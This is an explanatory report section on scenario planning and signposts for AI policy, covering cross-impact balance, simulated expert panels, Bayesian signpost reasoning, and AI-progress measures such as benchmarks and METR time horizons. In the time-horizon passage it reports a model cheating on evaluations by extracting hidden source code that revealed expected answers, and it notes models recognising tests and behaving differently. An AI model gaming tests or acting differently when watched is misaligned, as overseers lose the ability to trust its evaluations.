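This single variable summarises nine abilities, including language, creativity, vision and physical manipulation. Each has a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. If all nine could vary freely, there would be almost two million combinations. To avoid this, the main scenarios cover only cases in which the abilities keep advancing at about the same rates relative to each other. Eight variants relax this assumption. In one, overall progress stalls but AI becomes better at solving problems in narrow fields such as coding and mathematics.

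The OECD paper covers a wider range of progress than the British scenarios, which include no stall at the level of 2025, but its lower end was soon out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in their stalled scenario, AI in 2030 succeeds at least half the time on software tasks that take a person four hours. By February 2026, when the paper came out, the best models could already complete 12-hour tasks at about the same success rate, according to figures that the Government Office for Science cites.

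Scenarios built from a single variable also describe few of the conditions an institution would face. The invented regulator would learn what the models of 2030 can do, but not how many companies will submit them. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German framework covering 36 months, has the same limitation. Its three projections differ only in the speed of capability progress, although it does give them probabilities.

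The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took the opposite approach. Its team listed 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions and cut them to nine yes/no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. To keep the nine as independent as possible, the team dropped factors that matter mainly through their effect on others, such as a global economic crisis that cuts AI funding. It also dropped factors that mostly follow from others, such as job losses and the number of AI users, whereas GO-Science treats employment and adoption as separate uncertainties. Leaving these two out makes sense in a study of who builds advanced AI and whether it stays under control, but an employment ministry would need them.

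Nine yes/no questions give 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an American-Chinese arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not otherwise see AI as a top security priority. The four exclusions the centre explains would together leave 210 combinations. The team then relied largely on judgement to reduce the number to about ten, grouping combinations with similar storylines.

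The team also left out futures in which powerful models are free for anyone to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It excluded them because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because they were inconsistent, and it did not consider them unlikely. This is reasonable if the aim is to warn governments. But a government deciding whether to restrict such models would get a one-sided picture, because the cases in which openness does little harm are missing.

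Exclusions also depend on exact definitions. The centre's list of factors defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but its explanation of one exclusion, which removes 64 combinations, defines a narrow lead as at least one year.

Twenty experts from outside the AI industry then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long stand-off was more plausible, so the arms-race scenario now has an ending for each. The final version, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, has five scenarios with two endings each. For readers' convenience, the Centre plots them on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated AI development is, but admits that neither is precisely defined.

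### Cross-impact balance

In both exercises, planners mostly decided whether outcomes could occur together. Cross-impact balance instead scores how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of the others. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours).

The invented scores below cover three factors: AI progress, security and adoption. Each row shows how one state of a factor affects the outcomes named at the top.

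| | Rapid progress | Good security | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rapid progress** | – | −2 | +2 |
| **Slow progress** | – | +2 | −2 |
| **Good security** | −2 | – | +1 |
| **Poor security** | +2 | – | −1 |
| **Wide adoption** | +1 | 0 | – |
| **Narrow adoption** | −1 | 0 | – |

The panel might reason that safety work lags behind rapid progress, that developers who skip safety tests move faster, and that wide adoption brings in money for research. The opposite outcomes get the same numbers with the signs reversed, so rapid progress counts +2 towards poor security.

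The scenario with rapid progress, poor security and wide adoption is consistent because each factor is in the state that the other two favour. Rapid progress gets 2 points from poor security and 1 from wide adoption, for a total of +3. Rapid progress favours poor security. Wide adoption gets 2 points from rapid progress and loses 1 because of poor security, which leaves +1. If adoption were narrow instead, the other two factors would still favour wide adoption by one point, so the scenario would be inconsistent.

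In symbols, let zᵢ be the state of factor i in scenario z, and let C(i, zᵢ → j, l) be the score that this state gives to state l of factor j. The total support for state l is:

θ(j, l) = Σ C(i, zᵢ → j, l), summed over every factor i except j

A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has more support than the one in the scenario.

Only two of the eight combinations pass. One is the scenario just tested, which resembles Take-Off. The other has slow progress, good security and narrow adoption, like Slow Burn. Suppose the panel decides that security matters more to customers and raises its effect on adoption from 1 point to 3. Rapid progress and poor security now give wide adoption a score of 2 − 3 = −1, so adoption is narrow. The two consistent scenarios become capable but insecure AI that few organisations use, and less capable but secure AI that many use. Neither appears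 in the British set. Changing this one judgement replaces both scenarios, which is a good reason for planners to publish their scores and try different ones.

Consistency in this sense means that a situation would tend to sustain itself, not that it is likely. An inconsistent situation can last for years while things adjust, and a regulator may have to work through such a period, for instance when AI has become very capable but organisations have only begun to adopt it. Ross and Ross also warn that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still not make sense as a story. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that cross-impact balance and morphological analysis both produce an end state but not the events that lead to it.

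### Language models as expert panels

Cross-impact balance takes a lot of expert time. Fifteen factors with three states each, for example, need 1,890 scores. Ross and Ross delegated this work to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in a trial on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. They had this one model simulate five experts in fields such as policy, technology and public behaviour, and instructed it to make them argue and not agree too quickly. The simulated panel chose 15 factors, scored their effects on each other and rated its confidence in each score. Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations, randomly varying the scores. A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one.

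The trial showed that the procedure works from start to finish and leaves a record that people can check, although the transcripts run to more than 250,000 words. The random variations tested how sensitive the scenarios were to errors in the scores, but not whether the scores were sensible. The results include no comparison with a panel of human experts. Because one model played all five characters, their opinions were not independent.

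Other research suggests that such panels may lack variety. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested models in two domains where questions have many valid answers and found that leading models often returned to a few standard ones. They did not test scenario building, but if the same pattern holds for lists of drivers, a simulated panel will tend to name the familiar ones.

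Using several different models might help, but choosing the most dissimilar ones is not necessarily best. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) grouped models by how they reasoned through a common set of tasks, then had selected models vote on forecasts. Choosing the most dissimilar models did not consistently improve the forecasts, and the paper concluded that representing each distinct style of reasoning matters more. But it measured accuracy, and a model with unusual views may make a forecast less accurate while still giving a scenario team an idea that nobody else had.

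Polyscene automates scenario building without a language model. An analyst specifies the actors, what they want and which events are possible. The program searches for every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can bring about. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it the relations between six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. The program's scenarios included wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries, including all three wars that broke out among these countries in the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time. In a second test, on shipping, the program's scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

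These results are encouraging, but the test was retrospective. The starting data came from 2021, but the researchers published the model in 2026. When they chose which countries and events to include, they could have already known which wars and disruptions had happened. A fairer test would set the rules and publish the scenarios before the events.

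## Choosing signposts and reading what they show

Once a team has written its scenarios, it needs signposts to show which one is becoming more likely. Good signposts are rare because the clearest signs tend to appear late, and early signs usually fit several scenarios.

### From assumptions to signposts

RAND introduced signposts as part of assumption-based planning, a method it developed for the US Army around 1990. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which works badly in very uncertain times. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a procedure that starts from an existing plan. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on, identify those that could plausibly fail within the planning period, and define signposts for them. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable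 an assumption is. Planners then choose actions to influence whether an assumption fails, and prepare in case it does.

An assumption counts as important only if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective met this test. Its assumption that it would fight alongside other countries' forces did not, because it would have operated in the same way alone. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a draft of the Army's future doctrine. Eight were implicit, the kind they expected to be the hardest to find and the most fruitful. RAND's later book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

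To find out what could break the assumptions, the team asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. They had to guess what the Army did by then, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. One question was whether the United Nations had become cohesive and strong enough militarily to enforce sanctions. The exercise discouraged people from extrapolating current events, and the questions they asked could nearly serve as signposts.

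Technological assumptions were easier to monitor than political ones. If rivals were learning to defeat American long-range weapons, they would have to demonstrate the technology and then put it into service, and the time between those two stages was fairly well known. Signs that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman were much harder to define. Dewar and colleagues thought even UN interventions in three of the next four conflicts would be ambiguous. Planners would have to weigh incidents that supported the idea against those that did not.

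The invented regulator's inspection rule depends on three assumptions: that no more than ten models arrive each year, that developers submit them before selling them, and that the country's courts can reach the developers. If a foreign developer sold an uninspected model online and ignored the regulator's letters, that would be a signpost that the third assumption may not hold. Starting from assumptions keeps the list of signposts short, because the staff watch only for things that would make them change the rule. If the rule fails in the same way in two of the four scenarios, the staff may not need to know which of the two they are in. However, the method will not reveal a development that affects none of the listed assumptions.

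Dewar and colleagues illustrate signposts with Peter Schwartz's story about his former team at Shell. Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. European countries informally limited the Soviet Union to 35% of their oil and gas markets, and prices could collapse if they dropped the limit. Shell's planners reasoned that this would require a political opening in Moscow, and listed people who might lead one. The list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist he made his chief adviser in 1985. The story shows how specific a political signpost can be, but it is weak evidence that the technique works, because Schwartz was describing his own team's success and gives no count of signposts that proved useless.

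### What makes a good signpost

A signpost must separate the scenarios. Investment in AI will probably rise in all four of the regulator's scenarios, so a rise in investment would not help the staff to tell them apart. They also need to be able to observe the signpost. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, combine these two requirements in a formula:

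informativeness = relevance × observability

Relevance is how closely a quantity tracks the uncertainty that matters. Observability is how well the available data measure that quantity, and it depends on accuracy (little systematic error) and precision (little random noise). Developers' private plans to release free models would be highly relevant, but the regulator cannot see them. The number of newly registered AI companies is easy to observe but less relevant, because most of those companies will never build an advanced model.

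Raso and colleagues tested their criteria on flood records from Niamey, the capital of Niger. They imagined that in 1985 the city had adopted a plan to raise its levees if flows above 2,000 cubic metres per second became more frequent than once in 25 years. One signpost was the average of each year's highest flow over the previous 15 years. The other was the single highest flow in 25 years. The average is more precise, but it barely responds if floods become more variable around the same typical level. The maximum responds to changes in both the typical level and the variability, but it is noisier.

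The average began to rise in 1997, while the maximum stayed below its lowest possible trigger value until 2010. Raso and colleagues therefore describe the average as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation. But the average did not pass its highest possible trigger value until 2012, the same year the maximum gave a clear result, so officials who insisted on certainty would have gained nothing from the early warning. The test used a single river and a hypothetical plan, and Raso and colleagues accept that some risk of false and missed signals remained.

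A signpost must also appear early enough to leave time for a response. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, describe the signposts of the Delta Programme, the Dutch plan for coping with floods and water shortages. They distinguish measurements of outside conditions, such as sea level, from measurements of performance, such as flood damage. Outside conditions usually give an earlier signal because they are closer to the cause and fewer other things affect them, but officials often find performance measurements more convincing because they relate directly to the officials' objectives.

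Even two measurements of outside conditions can reveal a change at very different times. In simulations of a future with 4°C of warming by 2100, a worsening shortage of rain became statistically detectable between about 2025 and 2035, while a fall in average summer river flow took until about 2035 to 2045. For the regulator, the number of models waiting for inspection is the convincing measure, but it rises only after the backlog has begun. The number of months by which free models lag behind closed ones should change earlier.

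The fourth test is whether anybody could fake the signpost. Dewar and colleagues give the examples of an enemy who sends false messages and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. Faking is a particular risk for an AI regulator because the companies it regulates produce much of the data. A developer that wants lighter rules could delay a release or publish only flattering test results. A signpost is safer if it is hard to fake or if someone with no stake in the decision can measure it.

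Finally, someone has to monitor each signpost, and the Dutch list names who should. For example, a Signal Group of ten experts watches sea-level projections, while regional programmes record how often storm barriers close. Haasnoot and colleagues also want signposts to be connected to the institutions that make the decisions. This was difficult even in the Netherlands, where some of those involved asked why they needed the system when the programme already had scenarios and a review every six years. The programme was not yet using the full system when the paper came out, so the paper shows how to design one but not whether it leads to better decisions.

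The signposts also need checking as a set. Raso and colleagues want the set to be as small as possible while still complete, meaning that every uncertainty that could make the policy fail affects at least one signpost. One signpost can cover two uncertainties if both call for the same response. More rain and more paved land both increase a river's flow, so a city that would raise its levees in either case can just measure the flow. If rain and paving called for different responses, the city would need to measure each separately.

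### How much one signpost can tell

Suppose that the regulator's staff consider their four scenarios equally likely. Their signpost is that, by the end of 2028, a free model matches the best closed model within six months of its release. They estimate how likely this is in each scenario, then use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities:

P(scenario | signpost) = P(signpost | scenario) × P(scenario) / P(signpost)

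The overall chance of seeing the signpost is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 45%. The new probability of the first scenario is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.45, or about 44%.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of signpost | If it appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to build, given away | 25% | 80% | 44% | 9% |
| Expensive to build, given away | 25% | 60% | 33% | 18% |
| Cheap to build, kept in-house | 25% | 30% | 17% | 32% |
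| Expensive to build, kept in-house | 25% | 10% | 6% | 41% |

The signpost is eight times as likely in the first scenario as in the last, so when it appears, the first becomes eight times as probable as the last. But the other three scenarios still have a combined probability of 56%, so a director who treated the signpost as proof of the first would be wrong more often than right. If the signpost does not appear, the probability of the last scenario rises to 41%. The signpost therefore needs a deadline, and somebody should record when the deadline passes without it.

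The staff can also calculate how much they should expect to learn before they look. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Four equally likely scenarios have an uncertainty of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions with reliable answers would be enough to identify the right one. If the signpost appears, 1.71 bits remain, and if it does not, 1.81 bits remain. These two results have chances of 45% and 55%, so the average remaining uncertainty is 1.77 bits. The signpost therefore reduces the uncertainty by an average of about 0.23 bits, or 12%. A perfect yes-or-no signpost, one that always appears in two of the scenarios and never in the other two, would reduce it by 1 bit.

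A dramatic signpost can provide very little information on average. If its chances of appearing under each scenario were 8, 6, 3 and 1% instead of 80, 60, 30 and 10%, seeing it would change the scenarios' probabilities by exactly as much. But it would appear less than 5% of the time, and not seeing it would barely change those probabilities. The expected information from checking for it would be only about 0.01 bits.

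All these numbers depend on estimates that experts may dispute. As one remedy, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing a colleague's model and putting in your own probabilities. If the staff do this and reach similar results, their disagreement matters little, but if the results differ, they know which estimate to argue about.

### When two signposts have one cause

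Suppose a second signpost appears, a sharp fall in the price of using AI models, and it is as likely in each scenario as the first was. If the two signposts are independent within each scenario, the staff can multiply their chances, and the probabilities of the four scenarios become about 58, 33, 8 and 1%. The last scenario started at 25% and is now below 1%.

But both signposts could result from one company's decision to give away a powerful model, since this also forces its rivals to cut prices. Once the staff have seen the free model, they should expect the price cut in any scenario. If its chance is then 95, 90, 85 and 80% across the four scenarios, seeing it only moves their probabilities from 44, 33, 17 and 6% to 46, 33, 16 and 5%. Counting the price cut as independent evidence would make the last scenario look about a fifth as likely as it is.

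The staff should ask whether seeing one signpost would make them expect another even if they already knew which scenario they were in. If it would, the second signpost partly repeats the evidence from the first. Asking only whether the two tend to appear together does not help, because two good signposts of the same scenario will.

Raso and colleagues warn that related signposts can give a false sense of confirmation. In their Niger case, both signposts use the same yearly flood measurements, and they would change almost together if the typical flood changed and nothing else did. Haasnoot and colleagues still recommend using several signposts, because together they can give a more reliable and convincing signal, but they want analysts to correct for correlation. Both are right, because a second signpost that measures the same thing can still help if its errors are unrelated to the first's,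 as with two thermometers in the same room.

### False alarms and late warnings

Many signposts are measurements, so someone has to choose the value that counts as a warning. The regulator's trigger is a gap of less than six months between closed and free models. Suppose the true gap is now 12 months and the staff estimate it every quarter. Experts disagree about when one model matches another, so the estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of three months. If the world is moving towards free models, the true gap shrinks by one month per quarter.

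The table compares four rules. A false alarm is one that sounds while the true gap stays at 12 months. The last column gives the first reading by which the chance of an alarm exceeds 50% when the gap is shrinking. The calculations assume normally distributed errors that are unrelated from one quarter to the next.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Alarm likely by |
|---|---|---|
| One reading below 6 months | 9% | Fifth reading |
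| One reading below 9 months | 50% | Second reading |
| Two readings in a row below 9 months | 7% | Fifth reading |
| One reading below 9 months, half the scatter | 9% | Third reading |

Raising the threshold from six to nine months brings the warning forward by three quarters but gives the regulator a false alarm about every other year. Waiting for a second reading removes most of the false alarms but also nearly all of the extra warning time, and it helps less than the table suggests if one disputed model distorts both readings. Only better measurement improves the trade-off between early warning and false alarms. Halving the scatter in the readings brings the warning forward by six months, with no more false alarms than under the original rule.

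The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* describes a choice between unnecessary costs from adapting too early and avoidable damage from adapting too late. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by statistical significance, which is roughly how often chance alone would produce a trend that strong. A signal could be strong below 5%, moderate from 5 to 15% and weak up to 25%. A weak signal may justify more research, while building a large dyke usually requires a strong one. But a dyke can take 20 to 30 years to build, and if waiting is dangerous enough, the government may have to start building on the basis of a weak signal.

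By the same reasoning, a signpost has no practical value if the decision is the same whether or not it appears. Suppose that failing to prepare for the first scenario is twice as bad for the regulator as preparing for it needlessly. Preparing is then worthwhile if the scenario's probability exceeds one in three. The signpost determines the decision, because the probability rises from 25 to 44% if it appears and falls to 9% if it doesn't. If failing to prepare is twenty times as bad, preparing is worthwhile above about 5%. Both 44% and 9% exceed that threshold, so the director should prepare in either case, and the signpost's 0.23 bits of information don't affect the decision.

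### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good signposts by measuring how much each would change people's minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in world population below 5,000. A conditional tree starts with a person's current estimate of this risk. It then branches on whether particular earlier events happen, and each branch gives the person's new estimate.

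The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Interviewees named events that would greatly change their estimate and that they thought at least 10% likely. The team turned these into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters screened the questions, spending about a minute on each, and then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. Eleven experts also answered some of the questions on the shorter list.

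The main score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer is expected to remove. The calculation is the same as for the regulator's signpost, which scored 12%, but with two outcomes instead of four scenarios.

The superforecasters also scored ten popular AI questions from the prediction websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). A popular question about AI playing chess scored 0.00 when rounded to two decimal places. These websites do not select questions for how informative they are about extinction, so a method designed for that purpose unsurprisingly did better.

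Most of the interview questions in the comparison had also passed the screening, which gave them an advantage. The team had included two at random from the lower half, and one of these, about AI systems buying goods on their own, scored below most of the popular questions. But the screening was also unreliable. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was one the screening had removed and the team later brought back. It asked whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. That would be a terrible early warning, but the score doesn't reflect this because it measures only how much people would learn, not whether they would learn it in time.

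Individual answers had a large effect on the scores. The best 2030 question, which asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of areas of life such as banking, voting or travel, averaged 3.6% among the eight superforecasters. One of them scored it at 25%, while the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. That one person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That opinion may be worth knowing about, but the average hides how little most of the group would have learned. None of the differences between questions' average scores was statistically significant.

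Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about what to watch. The experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, and the superforecasters at 0.25%. The most informative question for the experts was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack an AGI that passes tests of alignment, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. This question scored 15% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters. If no such system existed, the experts would on average become more worried and the superforecasters slightly less, perhaps because the superforecasters would infer that nobody had built AGI at all. A government that adopted this signpost would need to decide in advance how to interpret it. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly found that worried and sceptical participants had quite different key questions, and that AI's near-term economic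 effects did not seem to be a strong key question for either group.

To test how signposts combine, McCaslin and colleagues also asked seven superforecasters to consider all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. On average, the forecasters would raise their estimate of extinction risk about elevenfold if all four events happened, from 0.94% to about 10%. Multiplying the average increases for the four separate questions would instead give a factor of more than 1,400, and a probability well over 100%. A few extreme answers inflate those averages, but the comparison shows why planners should ask about combinations directly.

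All these scores depend on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds. The first real check will come when the 2030 questions have answers and the institute can ask participants for new estimates. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models write such intermediate questions, avoids part of this problem. It uses data from a forecasting platform to measure how far forecasts of the final outcome actually moved from just before an intermediate question was settled to afterwards. The forecasts may still have moved in the wrong direction.

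## The measurements used as signposts of AI progress

Anyone choosing signposts for AI has to start from existing measurements. Sarma and colleagues sort these into five groups. Four concern a disagreement among AI experts, and the fifth concerns national security.

| Group | What to watch | State in early 2026 | What it could help settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests designed to defeat memorisation | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on others, such as FrontierMath | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
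| R&D automation | Share of AI research and engineering that AI does | Reports of large productivity gains, with humans still directing the research | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and how deeply firms adopt AI | Gains for some workers, nothing visible in national statistics | How far economic change lags behind capability |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading model | Whether extra spending brings diminishing returns |
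| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of skills in cyberattack, biology and autonomous operations | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | When knowledge becomes a usable threat |

It helps to track the groups separately because they can move independently, which a single index of AI progress would hide. For example, if R&D automation rises while economic utility stays flat, AI may be improving quickly inside a few companies with little effect on the economy.

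Sarma and colleagues rate computing power and capital spending among their most robust signals because these signals are consistent and independent, not because they predict when AGI will arrive. Whether extra spending still buys better models is a more useful signpost.

### How fast a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is a set of test tasks that developers use to compare their models. FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Experts wrote the problems so that it would stay hard for longer than most benchmarks. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In early 2026, models were still well below experts in RAND's table. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics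 has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Scores on that tier can rise by only 2.4 more points, however much models improve. MMLU, an older test covering 57 academic subjects, has also become saturated. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with about 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s.

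The rise from 5% to 97.6% is strong evidence that current methods had not reached their limit in mathematics, which the fluid intelligence row was meant to detect. But officials who had relied on this test alone now need another to detect the next change.

High scores can also mislead when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the test. FrontierMath raised a similar worry, because OpenAI had paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's results. Contamination cannot explain every result, though. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes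 models producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, for which no one had a solution that could have leaked.

Both problems get worse when people have a stake in the score their work receives. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Meta, for example, tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, though it differed substantially from the model Meta released. OpenAI expects models to become better at recognising evaluations. A model that identifies a task as a likely test may behave differently in ordinary use, so its test results are weaker evidence.

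RAND's table was already becoming out of date before anyone could use it. It places models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns, but another chapter of the same review reports that a Google model scored roughly 85% in February 2026. The sensitive capabilities row also became out of date quickly. It rates models as having a limited ability to carry out operations alone, which is hard to reconcile with the multiple hacking incidents driven by AI agents during 2026 that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions.

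Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, questions that evaluators keep secret, and a portfolio of tests that lose their usefulness at different rates. Changing the questions makes scores hard to compare from one year to the next, so an institution that wants to follow a trend should run the old and new tests side by side for a while before dropping the old one.

### METR's time horizon

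METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures them by their 50% time horizon, which has no maximum score. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not the model. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

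METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours, a working week, and k is 1, the model would succeed at 80% of ten-hour tasks but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean that a company can leave a week's work unchecked. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort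 the result.

A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. They come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a computer can't score. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that mistakes on these tasks rarely have lasting consequences and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He concludes that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong, because METR found similar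 exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels. The trend therefore has better support than any single measurement.

Time horizons became harder to measure during 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to a task. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

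METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited a doubling time of seven months since 2019, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

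Progress was weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Success rates in ordinary work are much lower than a one-week horizon suggests. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. The task length at which these agents succeed half the time therefore seems to be at most a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from this sort of data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice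 and that the gap is widening.

Some of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a task, who need longer than an insider would. OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks its researchers give the models. If they give better models harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI. She tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its general capabilities index. METR's horizon is better for tracking how fast models improve, but an organisation deciding what work it could hand over to them would learn more from tests on real work.

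### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, every other signpost gives less warning. Sarma and colleagues call this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Measurements of it that several organisations published in late 2026 seem at first to disagree.

The most thorough measurement came from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that the speed-up was about twofold, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*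 (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the earlier pace was 1, AI added about 0.7 and everything else added about 0.2.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure doesn't measure how fast models improve. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a company may need more automation just to keep up its existing pace. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which have much in common with the model doing the work.

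Anthropic's staff, answering informal polls, put their own productivity with the best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because a faster employee does not make a whole company equally faster. Suppose that AI makes people k times as fast at a share s of their work and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is:

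1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at half of their work, but doesn't speed up the other half, which consists of waiting for experiments and deciding what to try, their work overall goes only 1.85 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time at all, the overall speed would only double. The 50% share is invented, so the example shows only that a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Thomas Kwa of METR has used a similar model to ask what growth in Anthropic's code output implies about its research, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

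The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory credited to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without yet making it faster, but the later one may also reflect newer models.

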